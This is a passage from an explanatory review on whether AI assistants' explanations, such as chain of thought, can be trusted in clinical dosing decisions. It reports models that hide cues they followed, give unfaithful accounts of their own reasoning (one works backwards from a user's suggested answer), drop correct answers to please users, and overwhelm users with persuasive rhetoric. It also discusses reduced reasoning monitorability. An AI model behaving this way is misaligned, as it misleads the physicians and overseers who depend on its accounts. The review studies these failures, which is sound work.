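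The cues resemble what a hospital's AI assistant could find in a chart, such as a colleague's opinion or a dose carried over from an earlier admission. However, the questions were multiple choice, with one right answer. A model that writes a free-text recommendation has more room to either mention or omit what influenced it.

### Newer models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, later described such tests as unworkable because newer Claude models hardly used the cues. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* disputes this. The post describes an experiment, run largely by an automated system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini. All thirty still followed some wrong cues, though the newer Claude models did so less than the older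 ones.

All thirty models were more likely to disclose a cue when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this difference was an artefact, because a model that appeared to follow a correct cue may have solved the question itself on the second attempt. After the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without the cue, the difference fell to 19 points. This is mildly good news for decision support, since physicians most need to hear about the wrong cues. The GPT-5.6 models are an exception, because they followed wrong cues more than most other models and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 disclosed cues fairly often.

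The researchers rate the post's rigour as modest, and they failed to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. R1 followed wrong cues far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its explanations scored as far more faithful. This is partly due to the judge, a language model that decides whether each explanation mentions the cue and relies on it. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the much older Claude 3 Opus, R1's disclosure rate on the same transcripts fell close to the published one. Nobody had labelled the transcripts independently, so the experiment can't show which judge was right.

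Young's results are consistent with this. He tested 12 models whose parameters are public, and their disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. But when he applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A vendor that quotes a disclosure rate for its assistant should therefore also state which cues it planted and who or what judged the explanations.

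The problem also occurs with medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models and found that hints pointing to a wrong answer substantially lowered their accuracy. Two of the models almost never acknowledged the hint, while Claude did so about half the time. The order of the answer options, which had misled 2023 models, made little difference.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) recounts that a frontier model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of its two arguments must be wrong, and a general lean towards "yes" would explain the pair of answers better than either argument does. A physician could try something similar by asking, in separate conversations, whether the patient should have the full dose and whether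 she should have the reduced one.

### What the user gets to read

Most of these tests examine the chain of thought, but many users never see it. According to the Redwood post, the recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models tested show only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the colleague's note, the physician can't tell whether the note was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. Similarly, the low disclosure rates for GPT-5.6 could reflect omissions in its reasoning or in the summaries.

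Models with public parameters make it possible to compare the reasoning text with the answer below it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases in which his 12 models had followed a misleading cue and searched both texts for words connected with it:

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

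The models mentioned the cue in their answers in about a third of cases, and in either the answer or the reasoning in 88%. The gap varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in none of its 819 answers but in 93% of its reasoning texts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the reasoning alone mentioned the cue in only 20% of cases.

The word search is crude because it counts "source" as a mention of the metadata cue and "pattern" as a mention of the visual one, and a reasoning text thousands of words long will contain such words more often by chance. But *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used a language model as the judge and found the same tendency. It planted false clinical claims in some medical questions and bare assertions of the answer in others. The reasoning mentioned the planted text far more often than the visible response did. Bare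 assertions went unmentioned more often than false claims, which is unfortunate because an unexplained "the answer is B" gives a reader less to check.

Asking for the reasoning may not help either. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 test items designed to draw it out, while the five other models never did this. The researchers had derived this category of response partly from GPT-5's own responses, which may have inflated its figure. Even if such an assistant answers "Why 5 mg?", its explanation may not match its hidden reasoning.

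### How Claude added 36 and 59

Cue tests can show that an explanation omits something, but not how the model reached its answer. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. Because the second network is an approximation, they checked its predictions by suppressing features in the real model and observing how the output changed.

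When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. This feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and leads to a sum ending in 5. The two results together give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When it gave its answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through adjustments to its parameters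 that made right answers more likely, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

The explanation justifies the answer 95, since anyone can carry the 1 and check. It would be much less useful if the model had answered 85, because a user looking for the error would check the carrying, a step the model never performed.

In the same study, the model's written steps sometimes matched the computation that the researchers could trace, as when it worked out the square root of 0.64. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. In another case, the user suggested that the final answer to a calculation with this cosine was 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, though its written steps looked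 like an ordinary calculation leading to 4.

In a medical example, the model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and recommended asking about visual disturbances. It then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead recommended asking about loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders it had also represented. Pre-eclampsia was therefore at least part of the model's actual reason for asking about visual disturbances.

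Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of how the model reached its answer for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their method shows that one model can give both faithful and unfaithful explanations, but it can't measure how often each occurs, and a physician can't run the method at the bedside.

### Can a model observe its own computation?

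If a model had reliable access to its internal states, developers might train it to report them. Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that a concept produces in a Claude model, inserted this pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The concept wasn't in the text, so the model can't have inferred it from the conversation. This is evidence of some access to internal states, but a 20% detection rate is too low to rely on in a hospital. Noticing a strong artificial signal is also simpler than reporting which of many ordinary signals led the model to answer 5 mg.

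*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, for example after reading a false claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. The models' explanations for opposite answers were 96% as similar as their explanations for the same answer. Explanations for opposite answers should differ more than that if they report what changed the answer. Only GPT-4o's explanations changed to a statistically significant degree. It cited specific facts in one condition and wrote that it had no specific knowledge in the other.

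Similarity is an imperfect measure because a single "not" can reverse an argument without changing the rest of the text. Still, the result fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models are poor at identifying the smallest change that would flip their answers.

### Scores for each input

Feature attribution does not rely on the model's own explanation. It scores each input by its influence on the output. For an image, a saliency map can display these scores by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method that compares the case with a reference case. SHAP switches the inputs from the reference values to the real ones in every possible order and averages the change that each input causes.

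The choice of reference can change the explanation. We count the reduced dose of apixaban as 1 and the full dose as 0. Our patient is 82, weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2, so she gets the full dose. If the reference is a 70-year-old who is otherwise the same, changing the age to 82 leaves the dose as it was, so every input scores 0. If the reference patient also has a creatinine of 1.7, the scores depend on the order of the changes. If we change the age first, the dose falls, then rises again when we change the creatinine to 1.2. If we change the creatinine first, neither step has an effect. Averaged over the two orders, age scores +0.5 and creatinine −0.5. Both calculations are correct and describe the same rule applied to the same patient, but only the second gives any hint that her dose depends on her creatinine.

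Saliency maps can fail more badly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random ones. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps can't have shown what the classifiers had learned to look for. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it traces the outlines in the scan. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that different attribution methods often disagree about which features matter most for the same prediction, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them.

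Newer tools for looking inside language models have not yet been shown to help users. *Would this change your answer?* checks explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the input and observing what the model does. It found that interpretability tools gave no benefit, with or without reasoning switched on.

### Is chain of thought an explanation at all?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why a model gave an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every causally important factor (though not every internal operation), and the reasoning must be sound. They then show how chains of thought in existing experiments violate these conditions.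 For example, a model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16, use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment, and reach a right answer that does not follow from the steps it wrote.

They worry that people assume chains of thought are faithful and build on them. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought from extracts of the text. It labelled 21.7% as relying on the reasoning as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. The first version reported almost 25% under a looser definition.

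Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests set the wrong standard. They argue that any explanation in words has to leave things out, so one that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models from Meta and Google, and at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the cue test. But for one of the models, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations that they could examine contained a step that changed the model's answer when they made the model unlearn it. They also found that a cue could influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there.

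In the apixaban case, this would mean that the colleague's note leads the assistant to focus on bleeding, which leads it to recommend 2.5 mg. The reasoning would then be a cause of the recommendation, but the physician still would not learn why the assistant focused on bleeding. If she knew, she would probably discount the recommendation.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated many explanations for each question and found that, for one model and one type of cue, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the cue was close to 90%. They take the rise from one explanation to 16 as a sign of incompleteness, but some rise is inevitable unless the model never mentions the cue. If each explanation independently had a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A physician who reads one explanation would still have only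 a 10% chance of seeing the cue mentioned.

The stronger reply is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can take in a cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect the cue to appear in the text. But if the cue is itself a problem that the model can't solve without writing, the model's working should appear there.

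To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model mathematics questions they could not solve, with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which ruled out lucky guesses. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles hidden in an email exchange. In 21,272 runs, a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue. METR found only three of these in which the chain of thought plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and judge whether the model had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one.

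These figures depend on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. Under METR's definition, a chain of thought that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 is faithful even if it attributes the numbers to a dream, because it includes every step of the calculation. That definition is reasonable for a developer who wants to detect unwanted reasoning, but not enough for a physician who needs to know whether the creatinine value came from the laboratory.

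The detector's false alarms also matter if clues are rare. Suppose an improper influence affects 100 of 10,000 recommendations. The detector would flag 99 of those 100, along with about 376 of the other 9,900, so about one flag in five would be correct. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues often enough to study.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and METR warns against taking them at face value. They still disagree about how much a reader can infer from the text without a further test, and METR's answer depends on how hard the task is for the model. Which tasks are hard for a model changes as models improve. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models can follow a chain of five or six facts without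 writing anything down. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that it gives an observer less information about what the model is doing.

Many bedside questions are probably easy enough for a current model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The apixaban rule, for example, takes three comparisons and a count, so the model could probably determine the dose before it writes any reasoning. METR's result therefore gives the physician little assurance that the reasons the model then writes are the ones that led to its answer.

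## What happens when the user challenges the answer?

Many users test a doubtful answer by objecting to it. For example, a physician might type "Are you sure?" or "Shouldn't that be 2.5 mg?" to see whether the assistant keeps its recommendation. This often works with a colleague, because someone who looked up the dose will usually stand by it, while someone who guessed may back down. But a language model may drop a correct answer because the user seems to disagree, or keep a wrong one and supply more arguments for it.

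### Measuring whether a challenge helps

In a hypothetical test, a hospital asks an assistant 100 dosing questions with known answers and replies "Are you sure?" to each answer. The assistant's first answer is right for 80 of the questions. After the challenge, it abandons 16 of those right answers, corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and leaves the other 12 unchanged.

| First answer | Kept after the challenge | Changed | Total |
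|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, since 64 + 8 answers are now right. It falls even though the assistant was twice as likely to change a wrong answer (8 of 20) as a right one (16 of 80), because it had four times as many right answers to lose. If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *r* the share of right answers abandoned, then

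change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *r*

which here is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08. The challenge raises accuracy only if *c*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy, the assistant must be more than 4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely. A bare "Are you sure?" is therefore more likely to do harm when the assistant is good.

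The physician can still learn something from the challenge if she doesn't simply adopt the second answer. Suppose she looks up the dose herself whenever the assistant changes its answer. She does 24 lookups, corrects 8 errors, and ends with 88 right answers out of 100. Checking 24 answers at random would have found about five errors. When the assistant keeps its answer, she should be only slightly more confident in it, because it is right in 64 of 76 such cases, or 84%, compared with 80% before she asked.

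### Giving up correct answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured it in five chat assistants. In one test, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" even when the assistant had been correct. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

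Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to how developers train assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable. It later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

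*Are You Sure?* (2023) tested user challenges with a standard experiment. A simulated user gives the model a classification task, which the model typically answers in about ten words. The user then challenges the answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" If the model simply confirms its first answer, that answer stands. Many replies contain an apology but no clear answer, so the simulated user then asks for a final one. With that extra turn, the researchers could identify both a first and a final answer in 97% of conversations. Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17%.

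Some of the accuracy lost when users challenge an answer may have nothing to do with pleasing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) told models to look for problems in their previous answers without giving them new information, and the models' accuracy often fell. An instruction to find a problem implies that there is one. "Are you sure?" implies the same, because people seldom ask it about answers they believe.

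*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical advice. After each answer, the researchers argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Across both subjects, the models moved from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

The researchers knew the right answer and supplied it whenever the model was wrong, which may be why challenging the model looks worthwhile on these figures. A physician who is unsure of the dose can't do that, and if she suggests a wrong dose with conviction, the model may adopt it. Objections that cited a source caused the most changes from right to wrong, so citing a half-remembered guideline could be more dangerous than saying "I disagree". Once a model had changed its answer, it usually kept the new one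 through further objections.

Newer tests show large differences between models. WXXI News's *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes a test by Ashique KhudaBukhsh's group at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Each of five models wrote a set of true statements and lies, then judged which were which. A user then asserted the lies as facts, so a model that gave way was accepting a statement it had already identified as false. Claude held out better than the others, while Gemini and DeepSeek gave way more readily. This fits the cue tests described earlier, in which recent Claude models followed a user's wrong suggestion less often than older ones did. But it is easier for a model to reject a statement it has just labelled false than to defend a dose when the patient's chart is incomplete.

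A model could also agree with the user out of politeness and still give the right answer when asked afresh. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) checks for this in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. After a persuasive exchange, software asks the original question again without the persuasive argument. In the conversations printed in the paper, the model still gave the false answer. This result is hard to interpret because it depends on whether anything from the exchange was left in the input. If nothing was left, the change can only be random variation between runs, since talking to a model doesn't change its parameters. If something was left, the rest of the conversation was enough to keep the model on the wrong answer. A physician who has argued with an assistant should therefore open a new conversation before asking again.

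### Defending wrong answers

The main evidence for the opposite failure comes from management consulting. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group staff using GPT-4. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, published by MIT's business school. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetorical tactics in the model's replies to 72 consultants who tried to validate its output.

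When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting information. If they pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort and transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. If they still persisted, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes overwhelmed users with data and analyses they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

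Some of these replies are directly relevant to provenance. One contained an apology for the confusion and a statement that the consultant had apparently not provided any financial data. Others contained detailed calculations. A reader could easily mistake these calculations for a record of how the model had reached its recommendation, but the model generated them only after the objection.

Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 BCG consultants, not 72. Most likely, 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its answers, but neither account confirms this. If this explanation is right, seven in ten consultants never challenged the model in a way the researchers counted, and those who did may have been unusually sceptical or dissatisfied with its answers.

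Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem has a correct answer. He also thinks a model told to validate its answer will defend it, as people do. The model's age is a serious limitation because developers have since changed their training a great deal. The doubt about the problem is less convincing. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a team that included some of the same researchers gave BCG consultants a very similar problem and marked one recommendation as correct. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose it than consultants without AI.

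The study also observed only one firm's staff on one task, and no comparison group received neutral replies, so it can't show how many consultants would have accepted the same recommendation anyway. The pattern of escalation doesn't prove that harder questioning caused stronger rhetoric, because consultants would also have pressed longest in the conversations where the model was already producing arguments for a weak answer. And when a consultant asks for more justification, a reply with more arguments is partly what she requested.

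The Decoder reports on separate experiments in which language models tried to shift people's views on political issues. Models that piled up facts and evidence were 27% more convincing than models with a basic prompt. This result may not apply fully to a physician checking a dose, because the researchers had told the models to persuade and the topics were political. Still, a long defence full of figures could sway the physician even if none of the figures is relevant to her patient's kidneys.

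Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral answers, and have other language models, or "judge agents", criticise the output. Checking facts outside the chat is the soundest of these, because the drug label will not change with the tone of the conversation. A judge agent may share the faults of the model it judges, especially if both receive the same outdated creatinine value.

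### Why a model may give way or hold firm

The studies challenged their models in different ways, which may explain why the two failures look contradictory. The sycophancy tests mostly used questions with short answers and flat objections that often proposed another answer. The consultants had long conversations about an open problem and often asked the model to clarify or justify what it had said. A model is likely to agree if the physician writes "I think it's 2.5 mg", and likely to argue for 5 mg if she writes "Explain why 5 mg is right".

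*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same models can both stick to their first answers and overreact to criticism. A model chose between two options, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. When it could see its first answer, it became more confident in that answer and less likely to change it, an effect that disappeared when the answer was hidden. But the models also gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice, and more than a rational calculation would justify.

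This could explain the consultants' experience. By the time they objected, the conversation held pages of GPT-4's arguments for one brand, and a request for clarification added little advice against it. In *Are You Sure?*, by contrast, a sign of disagreement immediately followed a ten-word answer. This explanation is still a guess, because Kumaran and colleagues used short factual questions and nobody has tested both kinds of challenge on the same long task.

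A model can also appear to concede without changing its answer. GPT-4 told some consultants they were right but kept its recommendation. Training on people's approval could produce both behaviours, since raters may like responses that agree with them as well as responses that sound confident and well supported.

For the user, the content of the objection matters more than its force. Four possible objections to the apixaban recommendation illustrate this:

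| The physician writes | What this adds | A sound response | The likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Only a hint of doubt | Keep 5 mg, and mention the date of the test | Apologise and switch to 2.5 mg |
| "She's over 80, so it should be 2.5 mg." | A mistaken rule | Keep 5 mg, and cite the second criterion | Adopt the mistaken rule |
| "Justify 5 mg." | A request for arguments | Give the rule and the values used | Add irrelevant support for 5 mg |
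| "That creatinine is three months old." | A relevant fact | Advise a new blood test before relying on the dose | Repeat the rule, correctly applied |

Only the last objection could improve the recommendation, and the physician must already have found the date in the laboratory record to make it.

### Answers that software computes

Some systems use a language model only to interpret the user's question and use ordinary software to produce the answer. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, which lets users question conventional prediction models, including one that predicts disease.

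Suppose the hospital also has a conventional model that estimates a patient's risk of serious bleeding from her age, weight and creatinine. The physician asks, "What if her creatinine were 1.7?" A system like TalkToModel would handle this in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command from a fixed set, roughly "change creatinine to 1.7, then predict".
2. Ordinary software copies the patient's record, replaces 1.2 with 1.7, and runs the bleeding model on the copy.
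3. The software puts the result into a prepared sentence, such as "The predicted risk would rise from 4% to 6%."

Other commands can select a group of patients, count the model's mistakes on them, score each input's influence on a prediction, or search for a change that would reverse it. The design resembles MYCIN's but lets users type their questions in everyday language.

This protects the answer from both failures. If the physician objects to the 6%, the software can rerun the calculation and get 6% again, because her disagreement isn't an input to the bleeding model. The weak point is the language model's translation of her question into a command. If she asks what would happen if creatinine "went up by 0.5" and the language model translates this as "change creatinine to 0.5", the software will calculate correctly from the wrong creatinine value. An interface can reduce this risk by displaying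 the command next to the result.

A computed answer also describes only the model that the software ran. It doesn't show that the bleeding model is reliable or that the blood sample is recent. If a language model recommended the dose itself, there is no separate model to run, so the physician would have to change an input and rerun the whole assistant.

In Slack and colleagues' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures measure preference and don't show whether people who can question a model in conversation are better at rejecting its mistakes.

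### Does conversation help people reject wrong advice?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people recruited online. Each participant judged ten loan applications, using profiles of eleven features such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

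One group saw only the prediction. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of computed explanation, which covered questions from Liao and colleagues' bank such as "why", "why not" and "what if". A third got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options. A fourth used a similar chat that steered people towards the features they had relied on in their own decision. A fifth could type anything to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation method, ran it and wrote up the result.

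| Group | Final accuracy | Took the AI's advice when it was right and they had been wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with fixed options | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Chat that steered users | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

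All four explanation groups were significantly more likely than the first group to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. The GPT-4 group was also significantly more likely to do this than the dashboard group. Only the chat with fixed options significantly helped people accept good advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group's average reached the 70% that people would have scored by copying the AI every time.

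The GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long as the group without explanations but had almost the same accuracy. It was also worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the AI, although its members didn't report significantly less understanding. He et al. suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believed they understood the system better than they did.

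The explanations in this experiment came from real computations on the loan model, even in the GPT-4 group, so the overreliance can be explained without fabricated reasons. When the loan model was wrong, an accurate explanation of its calculation could still make the prediction seem well founded. GPT-4's fluent wording may have strengthened this effect, but the comparison can't separate the effect of wording from other differences, because the GPT-4 group could also ask free-form questions and spent longer on the task.

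The size of the effect is uncertain. The AI was wrong on only about three of the ten loans, so each person's score for resisting wrong advice is based on a handful of cases at most. The GPT-4 result is exploratory because He and colleagues added that group after registering their hypotheses. Most participants had no background in machine learning, and none was responsible for a real loan. They also had no outside source to consult, so if they doubted a prediction, they could only ask for another explanation of it. Our physician can check the drug label or order a blood test, and either could expose an error that further conversation with the assistant would not reveal.

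## Do explanations help people catch the system's errors?

A study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave people an easier task than the loan decisions in He and colleagues' study, because the right answers were all in a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 adults in the United States to mark facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals as correct or incorrect. For each article, the system had filled in five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding. About 30% of the system's answers were wrong.

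The system's own answers were all accurate, so the researchers had the same language model write plausible wrong ones. For example, one article describes a Scottish project that put out carrion for predators so they would eat fewer eggs of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct finding was that predators' raids on nests fell from 53% to 22%, and the wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35%.

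Each participant had one kind of help. Only a third could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
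| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People who read the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were correct. They worked almost twice as fast as people with the full article and were nearly as accurate. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

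### Working out the acceptance gap

To find each group's acceptance gap, we subtract the share of wrong answers it accepted from the share of correct ones. Irons and colleagues don't give either share as a number, but both follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if we assume that exactly 70% of the answers were correct. Let *h* be the share of correct answers accepted and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted. A judgement is right if the person accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so

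acceptance = 0.7*h* + 0.3*f*

accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f*, and adding them gives *h*:

*f* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

*h* = (acceptance + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

For the explanation group, *f* is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
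| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points |

We calculated these figures ourselves, assuming that 30% of the answers were wrong; the paper does not report them. If 28% or 32% had been wrong instead, the shares of wrong answers accepted would change by about two percentage points at most. In the paper's own tests, the explanation group was significantly worse at judging the wrong answers than either of the other groups, which is consistent with our figures.

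Overall accuracy hides most of this because correct answers outnumbered wrong ones, and it would hide even more with a more accurate system. Suppose people accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers from a system that was right 95% of the time. The explanation group would judge 95% of answers correctly and the full-article group 90%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, even though its staff accepted 60% of the errors. Accepting a wrong drug dose could cause a serious bleed, whereas rejecting a correct one may waste a few minutes.

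The acceptance gap also has limits. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that reliance should not be judged by how each answer turns out. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and its user 60%, she is sensible to accept its answer, even when it is wrong. That is a fair defence of the user, but an organisation still needs to know how many of the system's errors she will accept.

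The gap also doesn't measure what happens after a rejection. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, and two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell when it is. Both therefore have a gap of 100 points. When they reject its answer and classify the image themselves, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Overall, Avery is right in 10% + 90% × 0.8 = 82% of cases, and Blake in 55%. Likewise, a physician who rejects a wrong dose still has to find the right one.

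### What the CSIRO explanations were like

The researchers instructed the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate," although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. The result is therefore a warning about explanations that argue for an answer, and a model with neutral instructions might do less harm. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer.

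The task was also not safety-critical. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. Real users could often open the source as well as read an explanation. In an exploratory analysis, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts such as a location. The explanation group was less accurate than the full-article group on lists and summaries, which take more work to check.

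All three groups judged answers from the same system, with the same share of errors, but the explanation group trusted the system more. That group did not trust its explanations more than the other groups trusted their articles or paragraphs.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and source links separately. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and participants didn't know that half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. We calculated the gaps in the last column from the paper's figures.

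| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
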